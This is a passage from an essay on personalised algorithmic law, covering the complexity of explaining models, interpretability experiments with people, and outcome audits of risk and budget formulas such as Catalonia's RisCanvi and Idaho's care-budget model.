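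Most of those profiles fit no actual person. Even thirty traits produce about three times as many profiles as there are people in the United States. Officials can therefore check the profiles that real people have, or a sample of them, as they do in an outcome audit. But people's circumstances change, and a driver may later fit a profile that nobody has checked.

### What computer scientists have proved

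Trying every case is the crudest method, and a cleverer one might use the structure of the model. Since 2020, computer scientists have worked out which kinds of model allow such a method. *Model Interpretability through the Lens of Computational Complexity* (Barceló, Monet and colleagues, 2020) compares how hard it is to answer certain questions about one person's result for decision trees (flow charts of yes-or-no questions), linear models (points tables with a pass mark) and neural networks.

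Suppose a points table gives a driver a reduced limit at 5 points or more, with 4 points for being a novice, 3 for rain, 2 for darkness and 1 for old brakes. A novice with good brakes on a rainy night has 9 points. The smallest set of facts that settles the result contains two facts. Being a novice in the rain gives 7 points, which is enough whatever the other facts are, and no single fact gives 5. At least two facts would also have to change for the driver to escape the reduced limit, because removing the largest item still leaves 5 points. Both answers can be found by taking the facts in order of their points, largest first, and this method works just as well for a table with a thousand rows.

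Nobody knows of such a shortcut for a neural network. In the table below, a problem is "easy" if the computing time grows no faster than a fixed power of the model's size. For the hard problems, every known method can take exponentially long in the worst case. Most computer scientists believe that no fast method exists, but nobody has proved it.

| Question about a result | Decision tree | Linear model | Neural network |
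|---|---|---|---|
| How few facts would have to change to alter it? | Easy | Easy | Hard (NP-complete) |
| Do these particular facts settle it? | Easy | Easy | Hard (coNP-complete) |
| What is the smallest set of facts that settles it? | Hard (NP-complete) | Easy | Harder still (Σ₂ᵖ-complete) |
| If some facts are fixed, how many profiles get this result? | Easy | Very hard (#P-complete) | Very hard (#P-complete) |

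The results broadly support the common belief that trees and points tables are easier to explain than neural networks, but finding the shortest sufficient explanation is hard even for a decision tree. The last of the questions is hard for a points table, although Barceló and colleagues show that a computer can answer it quickly if the points are small whole numbers, as they would be in a table meant for people. They also prove, under a further technical assumption, that one of the questions is harder for deep networks than for shallow ones, for example with 36 layers rather than 6.

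Later work shows that combining even a few readable models can make the result hard to explain. *What makes an Ensemble (Un) Interpretable?* (Bassan, Amir and colleagues, 2025) examines models that combine the votes of several simpler ones, and shows that explaining the result becomes intractable with just two linear models. A solver can take the facts in one points table in order of importance, but a second table may rank them differently, so there is no longer a single order to follow. Combining a small number of decision trees remains manageable. The finding is relevant to people subject to several computed rules, because someone who has to pass two points tables to qualify for a benefit is in much the same position as someone facing a combined model.

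Interactions between traits can also make a rule harder to explain. *Do Feature Interactions Break Explainability?* (Refaeli, Elboher and colleagues, 2026) examines additive neural networks, which give each trait its own small network and add up the results. In these networks, a computer can find the smallest set of facts that settles a case with a number of checks proportional to the number of traits. Once the traits can interact, the task becomes as hard as for an unrestricted network, even if each interaction is limited to a fixed number of traits. To make the task easier, the designer can keep the interactions few and mostly separate, or the user can accept a stricter test of what settles a case, which may give a longer explanation than necessary. In trials on nine benchmarks, both approaches produced much shorter explanations than the usual algorithms.

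Each of those checks is a verification, meaning a proof that a network's result has a stated property for every input in some range. Verification is NP-hard in general, but Refaeli and colleagues note that the programs for it have improved rapidly. Machine-checked proofs of a rule's properties depend on such progress.

It may be easier to give an overseer a general picture of how a model behaves than to give a driver the reason for one result. *Unifying Formal Explanations* (Bassan, Huang and Katz, 2026) shows that, for a fixed set of records, a computer can efficiently find a group of traits, none of them unnecessary, that largely determines a model's results across everyone in the records. This holds even for neural networks, but the same kind of explanation for one person's result remains hard to find.

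All these theorems are about the worst case, so a particular network may be much easier to analyse. They still give reason to doubt any general promise to explain every result of every model. As Barceló and colleagues acknowledge, the theorems also measure only a computer's work and leave out human understanding. A computer can find the shortest explanation of a result from a points table with a thousand rows, but a person would still find the table hard to read.

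### What people notice when they can see inside

Readable models look less reassuring in experiments with people than they do in theory. In *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?*, Baer, Zhang and colleagues (2026) asked 200 graduates to predict how an AI would classify wavy curves. Under a simple rule, a curve belonged to one class if a certain stretch of it contained a peak, and to the other if that stretch contained a valley. Colouring on each curve showed which stretch mattered. Participants practised for 20 rounds with feedback, then predicted 20 more results without feedback.

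When the colouring marked exactly the right stretch of the curve, participants predicted 69 per cent of the results correctly, where guessing would give 50. When it overlapped with that stretch by only 70 per cent, they scored 54 per cent, close to guessing. Individual results varied widely around the 69 per cent average, with some people doing very well and others learning almost nothing. Of the 51 who saw perfect explanations, only 14 could say what the rule was. The curves were deliberately meaningless, so participants could not fall back on common sense as a traffic official could. But a real official would also not know how accurate the explanation was.

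Kruschel, Rosenberger and colleagues (2026), in *Can Conversational XAI Improve User Performance?*, used a model that predicts how many bicycles people rent in an hour. The model, an explainable boosting machine, has a separate graph for each trait, such as temperature or time of day, and adds up the amounts from the graphs. The researchers deliberately gave it too little training data, so that some graphs were visibly wrong. One showed more people renting bikes in high wind.

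The 42 participants spent an average of 74 minutes on the task. Afterwards they correctly answered 48 per cent of the questions about how the model worked (guessing would give 20) and identified 33 per cent of the regions where it went wrong (guessing would give 17). Half of them could question a chat assistant and the other half had written answers to common questions, but the assistant made no measurable difference. Yet the participants' own forecasts were better than the model's, with an average error of 99 bikes against 121. They may have used what they knew about cycling to correct the model without understanding how it worked. This is encouraging for rules about everyday matters, but less so for rules about which a reviewer has no intuition. The study is small and its results are preliminary.

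*Overcoming Algorithm Aversion with Transparency* (2025) reports another bike-rental experiment. The average error was 108.75 for people who could see the model's workings and 115.90 for people who could not, but the difference was not statistically significant.

An older and much larger set of experiments found that seeing a model's formula can make people worse at predicting what the model will do. *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Vaughan and colleagues, 2018) reports experiments in which a total of 3,800 people estimated the prices of New York apartments with a model's help. The model used either two factors or eight, and people saw either its formula or only its predictions. Everyone saw the same predictions for almost all the apartments. As expected, people who saw the two-factor formula were best at guessing what the model would predict. People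 who saw the eight-factor formula were the worst, behind even those who saw no formula.

The researchers then showed everyone an apartment with one bedroom and three bathrooms. The model priced it far too high because it added $350,000 for every bathroom. People who could see the formula could see why, but they stayed closer to the bad estimate than people who couldn't see the formula, apparently because the detail distracted them from how odd the apartment was. When the researchers added a note saying the apartment was unusual, the difference almost disappeared. People who saw the formula also did better at correcting the model when everybody wrote down their own estimates before seeing the model.

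These participants were members of the public who judged individual cases. A trained official reviewing a rule, with a month and a points table, should do better. Even so, publishing a readable model does not ensure that anyone will find its mistakes. The apartment experiments suggest two easy precautions: having reviewers write down the result they expect before they see the computed one, and flagging unusual cases for them.

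### Whether readable models predict as well

If readable models were as accurate as opaque ones, governments could avoid most of these problems by using only readable models. Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University, is the best-known advocate of this position. She and her colleagues argue in *Interpretable Machine Learning* (2021) that readable models are not generally less accurate, and that most methods predict about equally well from data in tables. The personal records that governments hold are mostly data of this kind. For high-stakes decisions, Rudin and her colleagues recommend using a readable model where possible, rather than an opaque one with an explanation attached.

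Recent comparisons largely agree that interpretable models can be about as accurate as opaque ones. In *Target leakage, not model class, explains reported accuracy in survey-based cardiovascular screening* (2026), an explainable boosting machine that screened survey respondents for heart disease had an accuracy score of 0.8430. Four opaque models scored between 0.8430 and 0.8440, and a fifth did slightly worse. The explainable boosting machine also processed 88,413 people in a tenth of a second, while one of the newest models in the comparison took 19 minutes. *Challenging the Performance-Interpretability Trade-Off* (Kruschel, Hambauer and colleagues, 2026) compared additive models with opaque ones more broadly. In *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (2026), Billa, Orlandi and colleagues judge it to be strong evidence against the supposed trade-off.

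Billa and colleagues tested 16 methods for producing readable models on 216 datasets. For tasks that sort cases into two classes, such as eligible and ineligible, no method was consistently best, and the characteristics of the data did not reliably predict which method would perform best. An agency would therefore have to try several. The methods that aim for the shortest possible model also took much longer to train, though a government could easily accept the wait for a rule affecting millions of people.

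Additive models do worse where the outcome depends mostly on complicated interactions, according to *Enhancing AI Interpretability with Localised Architectures* (2026), though they remain competitive on tabular data, especially small datasets. Opaque models are also still improving, so their tie with readable models in 2026 may not last. In *A Mechanistic Study of Tabular Foundation Models* (2026), a recent model called TabICL scored 0.888 on average over 24 datasets, while XGBoost, an older opaque method, scored 0.862. However, that comparison included no readable model, and TabICL was one of the competing models that gained almost nothing in the heart-disease study.

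Many of the readable models in these studies are also harder to read than a short points table. A reviewer can inspect an explainable boosting machine with forty graphs, some of them for pairs of traits, but few people would work out a result from it by hand. A fair test for a government would compare the opaque model with the longest table its reviewers can check.

How much a loss of accuracy matters depends on the rule. In the toy speed-limit example, giving an ordinary driver a limit of 95 km/h instead of 100 would add less than a tenth of a cent per kilometre in costs, so a readable model could be somewhat wrong about people without doing much harm. With bail, a small difference in predicted risk can decide whether someone goes to jail, so the same loss of accuracy could do more harm.

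### The comparison with judges

Casey and Niblett reject the demand for readable models because they think judges are even harder to inspect. Written opinions may only justify decisions that judges reached for other reasons, and lower courts make many rulings with no written opinion. Casey and Niblett instead want transparency about the human part of the process. They think a government should disclose what objective it gave the program and how it chose that objective, how programmers translated the objective into code, how they selected the data, and how the program has performed in audits.

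They are right that critics often compare the computer with an ideal judge. Their list would also expose many serious faults, such as a badly chosen weight or a set of records that leaves out rural drivers. But suppose again that a model sets the limit too high only for drivers with a certain medical condition who are driving at night. The objective, the code and the choice of data could all be correct. Only the audit could reveal the fault, and only if the auditors thought to examine that group at night. So their proposal depends heavily on the quality of the audits.

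The comparison also leaves out some differences. When a judge gives a reason, the losing side can challenge it on appeal, and later judges can ask whether it makes sense in other cases, even if it was not the real reason. A bad judge affects only the people who come before that judge, whereas a fault in a single model affects everyone with the relevant traits. Casey and Niblett accept that computers and people make different kinds of errors. Reviewers have more experience with human errors.

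A judge is also often the wrong comparison. A personal speed limit would replace a number on a sign, which any driver can read. With an opaque model, drivers would lose that check, however hard judges are to understand. The comparison is stronger for bail, where the computed rule would replace a judge's impression of the defendant.

### Tax and benefits law

A defender of computed rules could also point out that existing law is already too complex for anyone to understand. No accountant knows the whole US tax code. Benefits law is often as complex, and its rules can interact in ways that nobody intended. Suppose a parent earns an extra 100 euros a month and pays 20 of it in income tax. Her housing benefit falls by 50 euros and her childcare support by 35. She is 5 euros worse off for working more, although each of the three rules may look reasonable when read on its own.

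So nobody can fairly demand that one person be able to understand a whole computed rule. People can check tax law because they can divide the work. An adviser who prepares a return needs only the provisions that apply to that client. The calculation produces named intermediate figures, such as taxable income, and the adviser can compare each with a payslip or a receipt. The law's wording changes only by dated amendment. If the parent complains about her lost 5 euros, an official can trace 20 of the 105 euros to one provision, 50 to another and 35 to a third, and the legislature can change any of them.

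A large computed rule could also have these features. Its designers could build it from separate parts, each producing a meaningful result such as a crash risk or a braking distance, and publish a dated version whenever they changed a part. A team might then be able to check the rule even if it were longer than the tax code. A team can't divide up the checking of a single opaque model in this way, even a small one, because its numbers have no separate meanings for different people to check.

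Dividing the work may leave nobody responsible for reading the parts together. The official in charge of housing benefit can do the job perfectly and never see the parent's 5 euros. Analysts usually find such traps by calculating the net income of many example households, so even with ordinary law they check the combined effect by looking at results.

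## Auditing a rule through its results

An outcome audit tests a rule by putting cases through it and examining the results and their effects. The auditor does not need to understand how the model works, so the method works equally well for a points table and an opaque neural network. The audit has seven steps: defining what counts as an error, getting access to the model and the data, drawing a sample of cases, checking subgroups, changing one trait at a time in paired cases, comparing the rule with the general rule it would replace, and repeating the audit after release.

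### Defining an error

Casey and Niblett define an error as an application of the law that does not achieve its objective. This definition is hard to apply to a single speed limit, because the right limit depends on a driver's true crash risk, which nobody can observe. The outcome of one trip doesn't reveal that risk, since a driver might crash at 79 km/h under the right limit or arrive safely at 126 km/h by luck.

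Some errors show up in a single case, such as when the program uses another driver's conviction or breaks a requirement like "worse brakes never raise the limit". Other errors show up only across a group of drivers. If a group had 60 crashes when the model predicted 20, the model underestimated their risk and probably set their limits too high.

Even counting the outcomes can take legal work. Since 2009, prisons in Catalonia have used a program called RisCanvi to estimate whether a prisoner will reoffend, and these estimates inform parole decisions. Its training records show whether each released person went back to prison for a new crime within five years. But courts are slow, so some people return for a crime they committed before their first sentence, which does not count as reoffending. In *Model Multiplicity and Predictive Arbitrariness in Recidivism Risk Assessment*, Singh and Castillo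 (2026) describe a program they wrote to apply the legal definition. Researchers at the Catalan justice department checked random samples of its answers and explained the mistakes, and Singh and Castillo revised it until both groups agreed completely. They then used it to classify 17,500 releases, 17 times as many as RisCanvi was trained on. Some other systems count arrests instead, which is quicker but includes any bias in policing.

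The auditor also needs to know how much each kind of error matters. Among 1,881 people released in 2019, RisCanvi's predictions were right for 71.5 per cent. But 71 per cent of the group stayed out of prison, so predicting that nobody would return would have been about as accurate. RisCanvi missed 84 per cent of the people who did return. A points table that Singh and Castillo trained missed only 17 per cent of them, but it wrongly flagged 43 per cent of those who stayed out, compared with 5 per cent for RisCanvi. Whether the points table is an improvement depends on how lawmakers weigh missing a reoffender against keeping someone who would not reoffend in prison longer.

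An auditor also needs a definition of discrimination. Gillis, Stacy and colleagues (2025) applied two US legal doctrines to the same simulated lending decisions: disparate impact, the traditional basis of fair-lending law, and the consumer-protection ban on unfair, deceptive or abusive practices. Regulators have recently turned to the consumer doctrine as an alternative, and some treat the two as much the same. An auditor should decide which legal test applies before looking at any results, because choosing it afterwards would make it easy to reach a convenient answer.

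### Access to the model and the data

What an auditor can learn depends on what the agency hands over. Researchers usually distinguish four kinds of access:

| Access | What the auditor has | What the auditor can do | What the auditor still cannot learn |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black-box | The ability to submit facts and see results | Test a stated requirement and compare paired cases | How often errors affect real people |
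| Grey-box | Logs of real cases and the settings in use | Draw a true sample, measure subgroups and compare results before and after an update | Whether the training data caused a fault |
| White-box | The model, its training data and the program that trained it | Retrain the model and trace a fault to bad records | Why officials chose this objective |
| Outside-the-box | Design documents and internal test reports | Check the objective and the choices behind it | Whether the model behaves as the documents describe |

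According to *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (2026), the organisation that built a model typically has white-box access, while an outside regulator who arrives after something has gone wrong typically has only black-box access. But *Towards Auditing AI Systems in the Wild* (2026) points out that no group has a complete view. Internal teams know the technology best, while outside researchers and users often notice behaviour that never came up in testing.

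An auditor with only black-box access has to invent the cases, which can distort the findings. Suppose 5 per cent of drivers drive mostly at night, and a model gives a wrong limit to 10 per cent of them and to nobody else. The true error rate is 0.5 per cent. An auditor who invents 1,000 profiles, half of them night drivers, will find errors in about 5 per cent, ten times the true rate. *P2NIA* (2025) shows mathematically that an auditor who does not know the real population gets a biased estimate.

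Access to real records solves this only if the records are good enough. Zaccour, Binns and Rocher (2025), in *Access Denied*, simulated one of the simplest auditing tasks, measuring how far results differed between groups, for two models, one predicting reoffending and the other healthcare coverage. Common ways of protecting privacy in individual records, such as removing details, could make even these measurements much less reliable. Artificial records that imitate the real ones can also lose unusual cases, which are more likely to come from minorities. Totals with a little random noise added protect privacy with less loss of accuracy, but an auditor cannot use them to check a subgroup that the agency did not count. Zaccour and colleagues also warn that an organisation could release poor data to look cooperative while its disparities stay hidden.

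Few laws give auditors a right to any of this for a public service. *Law and the Emerging Political Economy of Algorithmic Audits* (Terzis, Veale and Gaumann, 2024) examines the most developed audit laws at the time, the EU's Digital Services Act and the UK's Online Safety Act, and both cover online platforms. A law that creates a personalised rule would therefore have to grant the access itself. It should also bind private suppliers, who Casey and Niblett warn may have commercial reasons to obscure how their programs reach their results. *Algorithmic audits of algorithms, and the law* (Le Merrer, Pons and Trédan, 2022) concludes, mainly from French law, that outside auditors without a legal right of access could face prosecution whatever they find.

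The auditor should also be independent. *A Framework for Assurance Audits of Algorithmic Systems* (Lam, Davidovic and colleagues, 2024) proposes an audit modelled on financial auditing, in which a trained outsider checks the system against public criteria and publishes at least part of the result. The auditor can either test the system directly or check evidence from the agency's own tests. Lam and colleagues, who are all affiliated with the audit company BABL AI, prefer the second approach, partly because auditors who run the tests themselves may be poor judges of their own work. Relying on the agency's tests is risky for a personalised rule, because the agency may never have tested the group that a fault affects. The auditor should therefore choose at least some of the cases. Terzis and colleagues worry more broadly that big audit firms will weaken such checks through standard procedures,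 subcontracting and tight deadlines.

### How many cases to check

Suppose an auditor checks 300 randomly chosen cases and finds no errors. If the true error rate were 1 per cent, the chance of finding none would be 0.99^300, or about 4.9 per cent. The auditor can therefore say with 95 per cent confidence that the true rate is below 1 per cent. In general, n cases without an error rule out error rates above about 3/n at the same confidence level. The size of the population hardly matters, so the auditor can draw almost the same conclusion from 300 cases whether the rule covers fifty thousand people or fifty million.

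If the auditor finds three errors in the 300 cases, the best estimate of the error rate is 1 per cent, but the true rate could plausibly be between 0.2 and 2.9 per cent.

A low average rate can hide a fault that is serious for a few people. Suppose a fault affects 1,000 people in a million. A random sample of 3,000 will contain three of them on average, but about 5 per cent of such samples (0.999^3000) will contain none, and an auditor who draws one of those will miss the fault. Even with three affected people in the sample, the auditor has to recognise that their results are wrong and work out what they have in common.

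The auditor needs 300 error-free cases from each of 50 subgroups, or 15,000 in total, to show that the error rate is below 1 per cent in every subgroup. Reviewing them at ten minutes each would take 2,500 hours. The auditor also has to sample each subgroup separately, because a simple random sample would include too few people from the small ones. Only 655 of the 17,542 releases in the Catalan data were of women, so a random sample of 300 would include about 11 women. The auditor could then rule out only error rates above 24 per cent for women, even if all 11 cases were error-free.

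Checking the cases where a fault is suspected takes far less work than enlarging the sample. If a fault affects every driver with a certain medical condition at night, an auditor who suspects it needs only a handful of cases to expose it. Doctors, driving instructors and people who handle complaints may be able to suggest which groups to check.

### False alarms

Error rates vary by chance, so some subgroups will look worse than others even under an even-handed rule. Suppose an auditor compares 50 subgroups with everybody else, using a statistical test that gives a false alarm 5 per cent of the time. If the rule treats all the subgroups equally well, the auditor should still expect two or three false alarms. If the tests are independent, the chance of at least one is 1 − 0.95^50, or 92 per cent. Combining traits creates many more subgroups to test. Twenty yes-or-no traits, taken two at a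 time, define 760 subgroups, for which the auditor should expect about 38 false alarms.

The auditor can make each test stricter. If each of 50 tests has a false-alarm rate of 0.1 per cent, the chance of any false alarm stays below 5 per cent, but the auditor needs roughly twice as many cases to keep the same chance of detecting a real difference. It often takes fewer cases to treat the first round as a search and draw new cases only from the subgroups that looked bad. A real fault should appear again in the new cases, but most chance differences will not.

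The auditor should publish the list of subgroups before starting. Otherwise a critic could keep dividing the population until something looked unfair, and the agency could dismiss a real finding as chance. But if the audit proves a breach, such as a driver's speed limit going up when the brakes get worse, the rule is faulty however many other tests the auditor ran.

Small groups also make good results uncertain. Singh and Castillo adjusted their points tables to narrow the gaps between groups defined by age, sex and nationality. In the version they recommend, the largest gap in the share of reoffenders missed was 5.9 percentage points on the 2019 releases, compared with 15 for RisCanvi. But if women made up their usual share of those releases, there were only about 70 of them, and fewer who reoffended. In a group that small, a gap of several points could easily be due to chance.

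### Paired cases

An auditor with only black-box access can still change one trait in a profile and see what happens to the result. Le Merrer and colleagues explain that the auditor writes the requirement as a statement that is true or false of any case or pair of cases, then searches for a violation. One violation proves the breach, and the auditor needs to show only the case and its result. If the search finds nothing, the auditor has statistical assurance but no proof, unless the search covered every possible input.

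Changing a trait step by step can reveal that it affects the result in the wrong direction. *The Hidden Assumptions Behind Counterfactual Explanations and Principal Reasons* (2019) gives the example of a credit model that learns to favour people who have spent two to four years in their job but not those who have stayed five or more. An auditor might miss this in a sample of real applicants, who also differ in many other ways. Designers can also prevent such effects. Singh and Castillo allowed no negative points in their tables, so a prisoner's progress in rehabilitation cannot raise the risk score.

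Changing each of 20 traits once for 300 sampled drivers takes 6,000 extra queries, which a computer can run in seconds. But a fault that occurs only when two traits are combined will appear only if some of the sampled drivers already have one of them. To find a fault that affects people with a medical condition at night, the auditor has to include people with the condition, or night drivers, in the sample.

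Some differences between paired cases are hard to judge. Bambauer, Zarsky and Mayer describe two defendants, Alex and Barbara, arrested on the same day for the same nonviolent crime. Alex moved into her home seven months ago and Barbara six. A program could rate Alex low-risk and release her while Barbara stays in custody. The example is invented but draws on a real pretrial tool. Any rule with a cut-off, including an ordinary age limit, treats people on either side of it differently. A paired test can show how much depends on one month, but a person has to decide whether that is acceptable.

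Paired tests can also miss discrimination. If an auditor changes only a driver's nationality, the limit may stay the same because the model doesn't use nationality. But the model may use postcode, and foreigners may live mostly in certain postcodes. Comparing the limits given to foreigners and to other drivers would reveal the difference. Some requirements are also too vague to test this way. Le Merrer and colleagues contrast a ban on showing advertisements to children under nine, which a program can check, with a ban on showing them shocking videos, which depends on what counts as shocking.

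### Comparison with the old rule

A personalised rule with errors may still be better than the rule it replaces. Coglianese notes in *Moving Toward Personalized Law* that general rules can have perverse results too. The auditor should therefore apply both rules to the same people and compare the results. In the toy speed-limit example, personal limits reduced the average cost slightly. But a driver whose limit falls from 95 to 79 km/h spends nearly four minutes longer on a 30-kilometre trip, so the auditor should also report who loses and by how much.

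The comparison should also include a simple personalised rule. In Catalonia, an outside audit recommended replacing RisCanvi with CatBoost, a method that combines many decision trees. Singh and Castillo's points table did about as well as CatBoost. Its balanced accuracy, the average of its success rates for people who did and did not reoffend, was 70.0 per cent, against 70.7 for CatBoost and 55.3 for RisCanvi. Comparing CatBoost only with RisCanvi would have made the extra complexity seem worthwhile.

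Past records may not show what would have happened under the new rule. For example, they don't show what defendants whom judges never released would have done if released. A trial in which randomly chosen districts adopt the new rule first would give better evidence than a simulation.

### Audits after release

The auditor has to repeat the audit once the rule is in force, because people will change their behaviour in response to it, as Barry and colleagues stress. The rule can also distort the data used to update it. *Model updating after interventions paradoxically introduces bias* (2020) examines the effects of updating a model on outcomes it has already influenced. Suppose a program correctly identifies a group of risky drivers and limits them to 79 km/h, and they crash less as a result. The new records make them look safe, so the retrained model raises their limit to 100, and their crashes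 increase again. A more complete model that accounted for each driver's limit could avoid this. According to the paper, such modelling is often impractical, because developers rarely think through how people will use a model until it is ready. The paper also notes that predictions that stabilise over successive updates are not necessarily good.

Repeating a full audit at every update would be expensive, but much of the work can be automated. The auditor can keep the 15,000 cases, run them through each new version and have people review only the results that changed. The auditor should also add new cases each time, since developers may otherwise adjust the model until it passes the old ones.

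### Results that change when the model is retrained

A model can be accurate overall and still give some people arbitrary results. In *Unstable Personalized Law* (2024), Talia Gillis of Columbia University made small changes to the training data of a model that predicts borrowers' credit risk. The model's overall accuracy stayed stable, but individual borrowers' scores changed. A legal rule based on such a score would change with it, even for someone whose circumstances had stayed the same.

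This happens because many different formulas can fit the same records about equally well while disagreeing about particular people. The formula that training produces depends partly on which records are in the data. For a neural network, it also depends on chance, because training starts from random numbers and takes the records in random order, both determined by a number called the random seed.

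Miller and Blume (2026), in *Diagnostics for Individual-Level Prediction Instability in Machine Learning for Healthcare*, measured how much a patient's estimated risk can vary for such reasons. They retrained each of several models 100 times and used every version to score the same 10,000 people. They began with simulated patients, whose true risks they knew. The models had almost the same average accuracy, between 72 and 74 per cent. But for a patient whose true risk was between 40 and 50 per cent, the scores varied widely. The table gives the range that contained the middle 95 per cent of them, in percentage points:

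| What changed between retrainings | Logistic regression (a simple weighted formula) | Two-layer neural network |
|---|---|---|
| A new sample of 500 patients | 26 | 49 |
| A new sample of 5,000 patients | 8 | 15 |
| Only the random seed, with the same 500 patients | 0 | 14 |

In these figures, the effect of the seed is a little over a quarter as large as that of new data, though Miller and Blume describe the two as comparable. The seed's effect is harder to justify, because neither the patient nor the evidence has changed.

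Records from a real trial of heart-attack treatments, in which 7 per cent of patients died within 30 days, showed a similar pattern. The neural network's estimates again varied more than those of logistic regression. But they varied most for high-risk patients, who were well above the decision threshold, so much of the variation did not change the decision. A personal speed limit is set directly from the estimate, so variation in the estimate changes the limit. In the toy example, an ordinary driver should have a limit of 100 km/h. If one training run put the driver's risk 30 per cent too high and the next 30 per cent too low, the limit would jump from 92 to 113 km/h.

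The Catalan study is more reassuring. Singh and Castillo compared 78 points tables with similar accuracy and similar gaps between groups. The tables gave quite different points to the same traits, yet all 78 made the same prediction for nearly 70 per cent of people. For the other 30 per cent or so, the prediction depended on which table the prison used. Any two tables agreed on 91 per cent of people on average, and the disagreements were mostly about people close to the cut-off. Singh and Castillo suggest that their extra requirements, such as the ban on negative points, may be why the tables differed less than those in earlier studies. They propose giving each prisoner the lowest score that any of the tables produces. This policy was right for 71.2 per cent of people, compared with 64.6 per cent for a single table, but it missed 31 per cent of reoffenders, compared with 17 per cent.

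Readable models can change a lot too. *Quantifying structural stability of transparent models for general insurance pricing* (2026) distinguishes the stability of a model's structure from that of its predictions, because models with different structures can make identical predictions. A driver would care mainly about the limit, but an official who had spent a month checking the old points table would also care about the structure.

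To test for instability, an auditor with white-box access can do the following:

1. Choose about 10,000 real profiles, with enough people from each subgroup, and keep them fixed.
2. Retrain the model 100 times on the same data, changing only the random seed.
3. Retrain it another 100 times on different random samples of the data.
4. Record the result each person would actually receive, such as the rounded speed limit on the dashboard.
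5. For each person, calculate the range of results and, for yes-or-no decisions, the flip rate.
6. Compare subgroups, and compare the ranges with a maximum set in advance, such as 5 km/h.

The flip rate is the share of all pairs of retrained models that disagree about a person. If 80 of 100 models would release a defendant and 20 would not, there are 80 × 20 = 1,600 disagreeing pairs out of 4,950, so the flip rate is 32 per cent. The highest possible rate is about 50 per cent, when the models are evenly split.

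Retraining a very large model 200 times could be expensive. An auditor who can't retrain the model can at least run the same profiles through the official version before and after each update and see which results change. *Predictive Churn with the Set of Good Models* (2024) calls these changes churn, and notes that an update can deny loans to people who would have received them before, even if the new model is more accurate on average. Some churn corrects old mistakes. Results that change when only the random seed changes are the clearest evidence of arbitrariness, because those changes aren't corrections.

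### What results cannot settle

An audit cannot settle a disagreement among lawmakers about a rule's aim. An auditor can estimate how many people a sentencing rule would imprison, but cannot determine from the results what prison is for. The auditor can at most report the results separately for each aim.

Auditors also miss harms that nobody records. If constant personal instructions make people afraid to go to a protest, as Penney and Schneier fear, crash statistics will not show it. Surveys and interviews might, but only if somebody thinks to ask about it.

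Some outcomes take years to appear. RisCanvi predicts reoffending within five years, so the results for people released in 2019 were complete only in 2024. An agency that retrained its model every year would have replaced it several times by then. The delay also distorts the training data. When Singh and Castillo trained their models as if it were 2019, they could include people released from 2015 to 2018 who had already reoffended, but not the others, whose five years were not over. All 1,958 people from those years in the training data were reoffenders. Early results help a little, since most people who reoffend do so within a year of release.

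### Bias in the model and abuse by lawmakers

Casey and Niblett think researchers can audit a program's results as they already audit those of judges. They add that a program's bias, once detected, is probably easier to correct than a person's.

Bias can be easier to detect in a model than in a judge if researchers have access to the model. They can give the model the same case twice with one trait changed, and repeat this thousands of times. They cannot do this with a judge, so they have to compare cases that differ in many ways. But much of what judges do happens in open court, whereas a driver has no easy way to compare a personal speed limit with anyone else's. Without a right of access, bias in the program could be harder to find than bias in a judge.

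Klass argues that personalised lawmaking would make lawmakers' mistakes and deliberate abuses harder to detect. He also thinks that giving people different commands without explaining why would threaten the rule of law.

Abuse could go unnoticed. Suppose a legislator wants to help a friend's haulage company. Under a general rule, the legislator would have to propose a higher speed limit for some class of lorry, and opponents could read the proposal and object. Under a personalised rule, the legislator could persuade the analysts to include a new trait, such as whether a vehicle carries a certain brand of tracking device. If the company's drivers happen to be careful, the model will associate the device with low risk and raise their limits. An outcome audit might reveal that vehicles with the device have higher limits, but it would probably also confirm that they crash less, so the trait would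 look like a sensible basis for setting limits.

Ordinary statutes can also hide favours, in technical wording that benefits one company. Disclosing how officials chose the objective and the data, as Casey and Niblett propose, would also help by letting critics examine some of the human decisions. On balance, audits could make bias in a model's results easier to find than bias in judges, if the law guarantees access. Klass's worry is still justified, because the results rarely contain evidence of a lawmaker's motive. To expose the favour to the haulage company, an auditor would need a record of who asked to include the tracking device and when.

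## Idaho's computed care budgets: one audit from start to finish

In the autumn of 2011, Idaho's Department of Health and Welfare cut the care budgets of many adults with developmental disabilities. A formula had set a yearly limit for each person. Twelve of them sued in January 2012, and their case, K.W. v. Armstrong, later became a class action for all of the about 3,600 people in the programme. Everyone in the programme qualified for long-term care in an institution under Medicaid, the US public health insurance for people with low incomes, but had chosen to live at home or in the community with paid help. The court records describe in detail how officials built the formula, what was wrong with it, and how hard it has been to replace.

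### From an assessor's answers to a yearly cap

The U.S. District Court for the District of Idaho's *Memorandum Decision and Order* (2016) describes how the department set each budget. Each year an assessor working for a contractor interviewed the participant, usually together with a guardian or relative. The assessor used a 20-page booklet, the Scales of Independent Behavior – Revised (SIB-R), to rate how well the person could do things like ask for food to be passed, and how often they damaged property. The assessor also ticked boxes on a six-page inventory of needs, where the options for toileting, for example, were independent, supervision, assistance and total support. The assessor added up the booklet scores by hand on separate worksheets, then typed the results into a computer.

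The software turned the answers into dollars. It started from a fixed amount, called the constant, and added or subtracted a sum for each answer. For a plaintiff known as K.C., the calculation for 2011–12 began like this:

| Step | Amount | Running total |
|---|---|---|
| Constant | $24,476.75 | $24,476.75 |
| Age | −$3,190.68 | $21,286.07 |
| Living situation | +$8,881.87 | $30,167.94 |

Further additions and subtractions followed before the software reached K.C.'s final budget.

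Participants then drew up a plan of the services they wanted, which could not cost more than the budget. State rules required them to acknowledge that the budget was a fixed amount. The department later argued that calculating a lower budget took nothing away from anyone until the department refused a service. The Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, rejected this argument in *K.W. v. Armstrong* (2015) because the budget capped what people could receive. The formula was a statistical model for predicting a person's needs, but its prediction also served as a rule because people could not normally spend more than that amount.

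### The cuts of 2011

The department had changed the formula in July 2011, saying it wanted to take account of where people lived. It reduced the constant from $54,965.65 to $24,476.75, changed the weights of other items, and dropped some, including whether a person needed help with mobility. A new item for living situation added money back, nearly $8,900 in K.C.'s case, but many budgets still fell. According to the Ninth Circuit, the letters announcing the new budgets contained the amount and a sentence about the information used to calculate it, but no reason for the cut.

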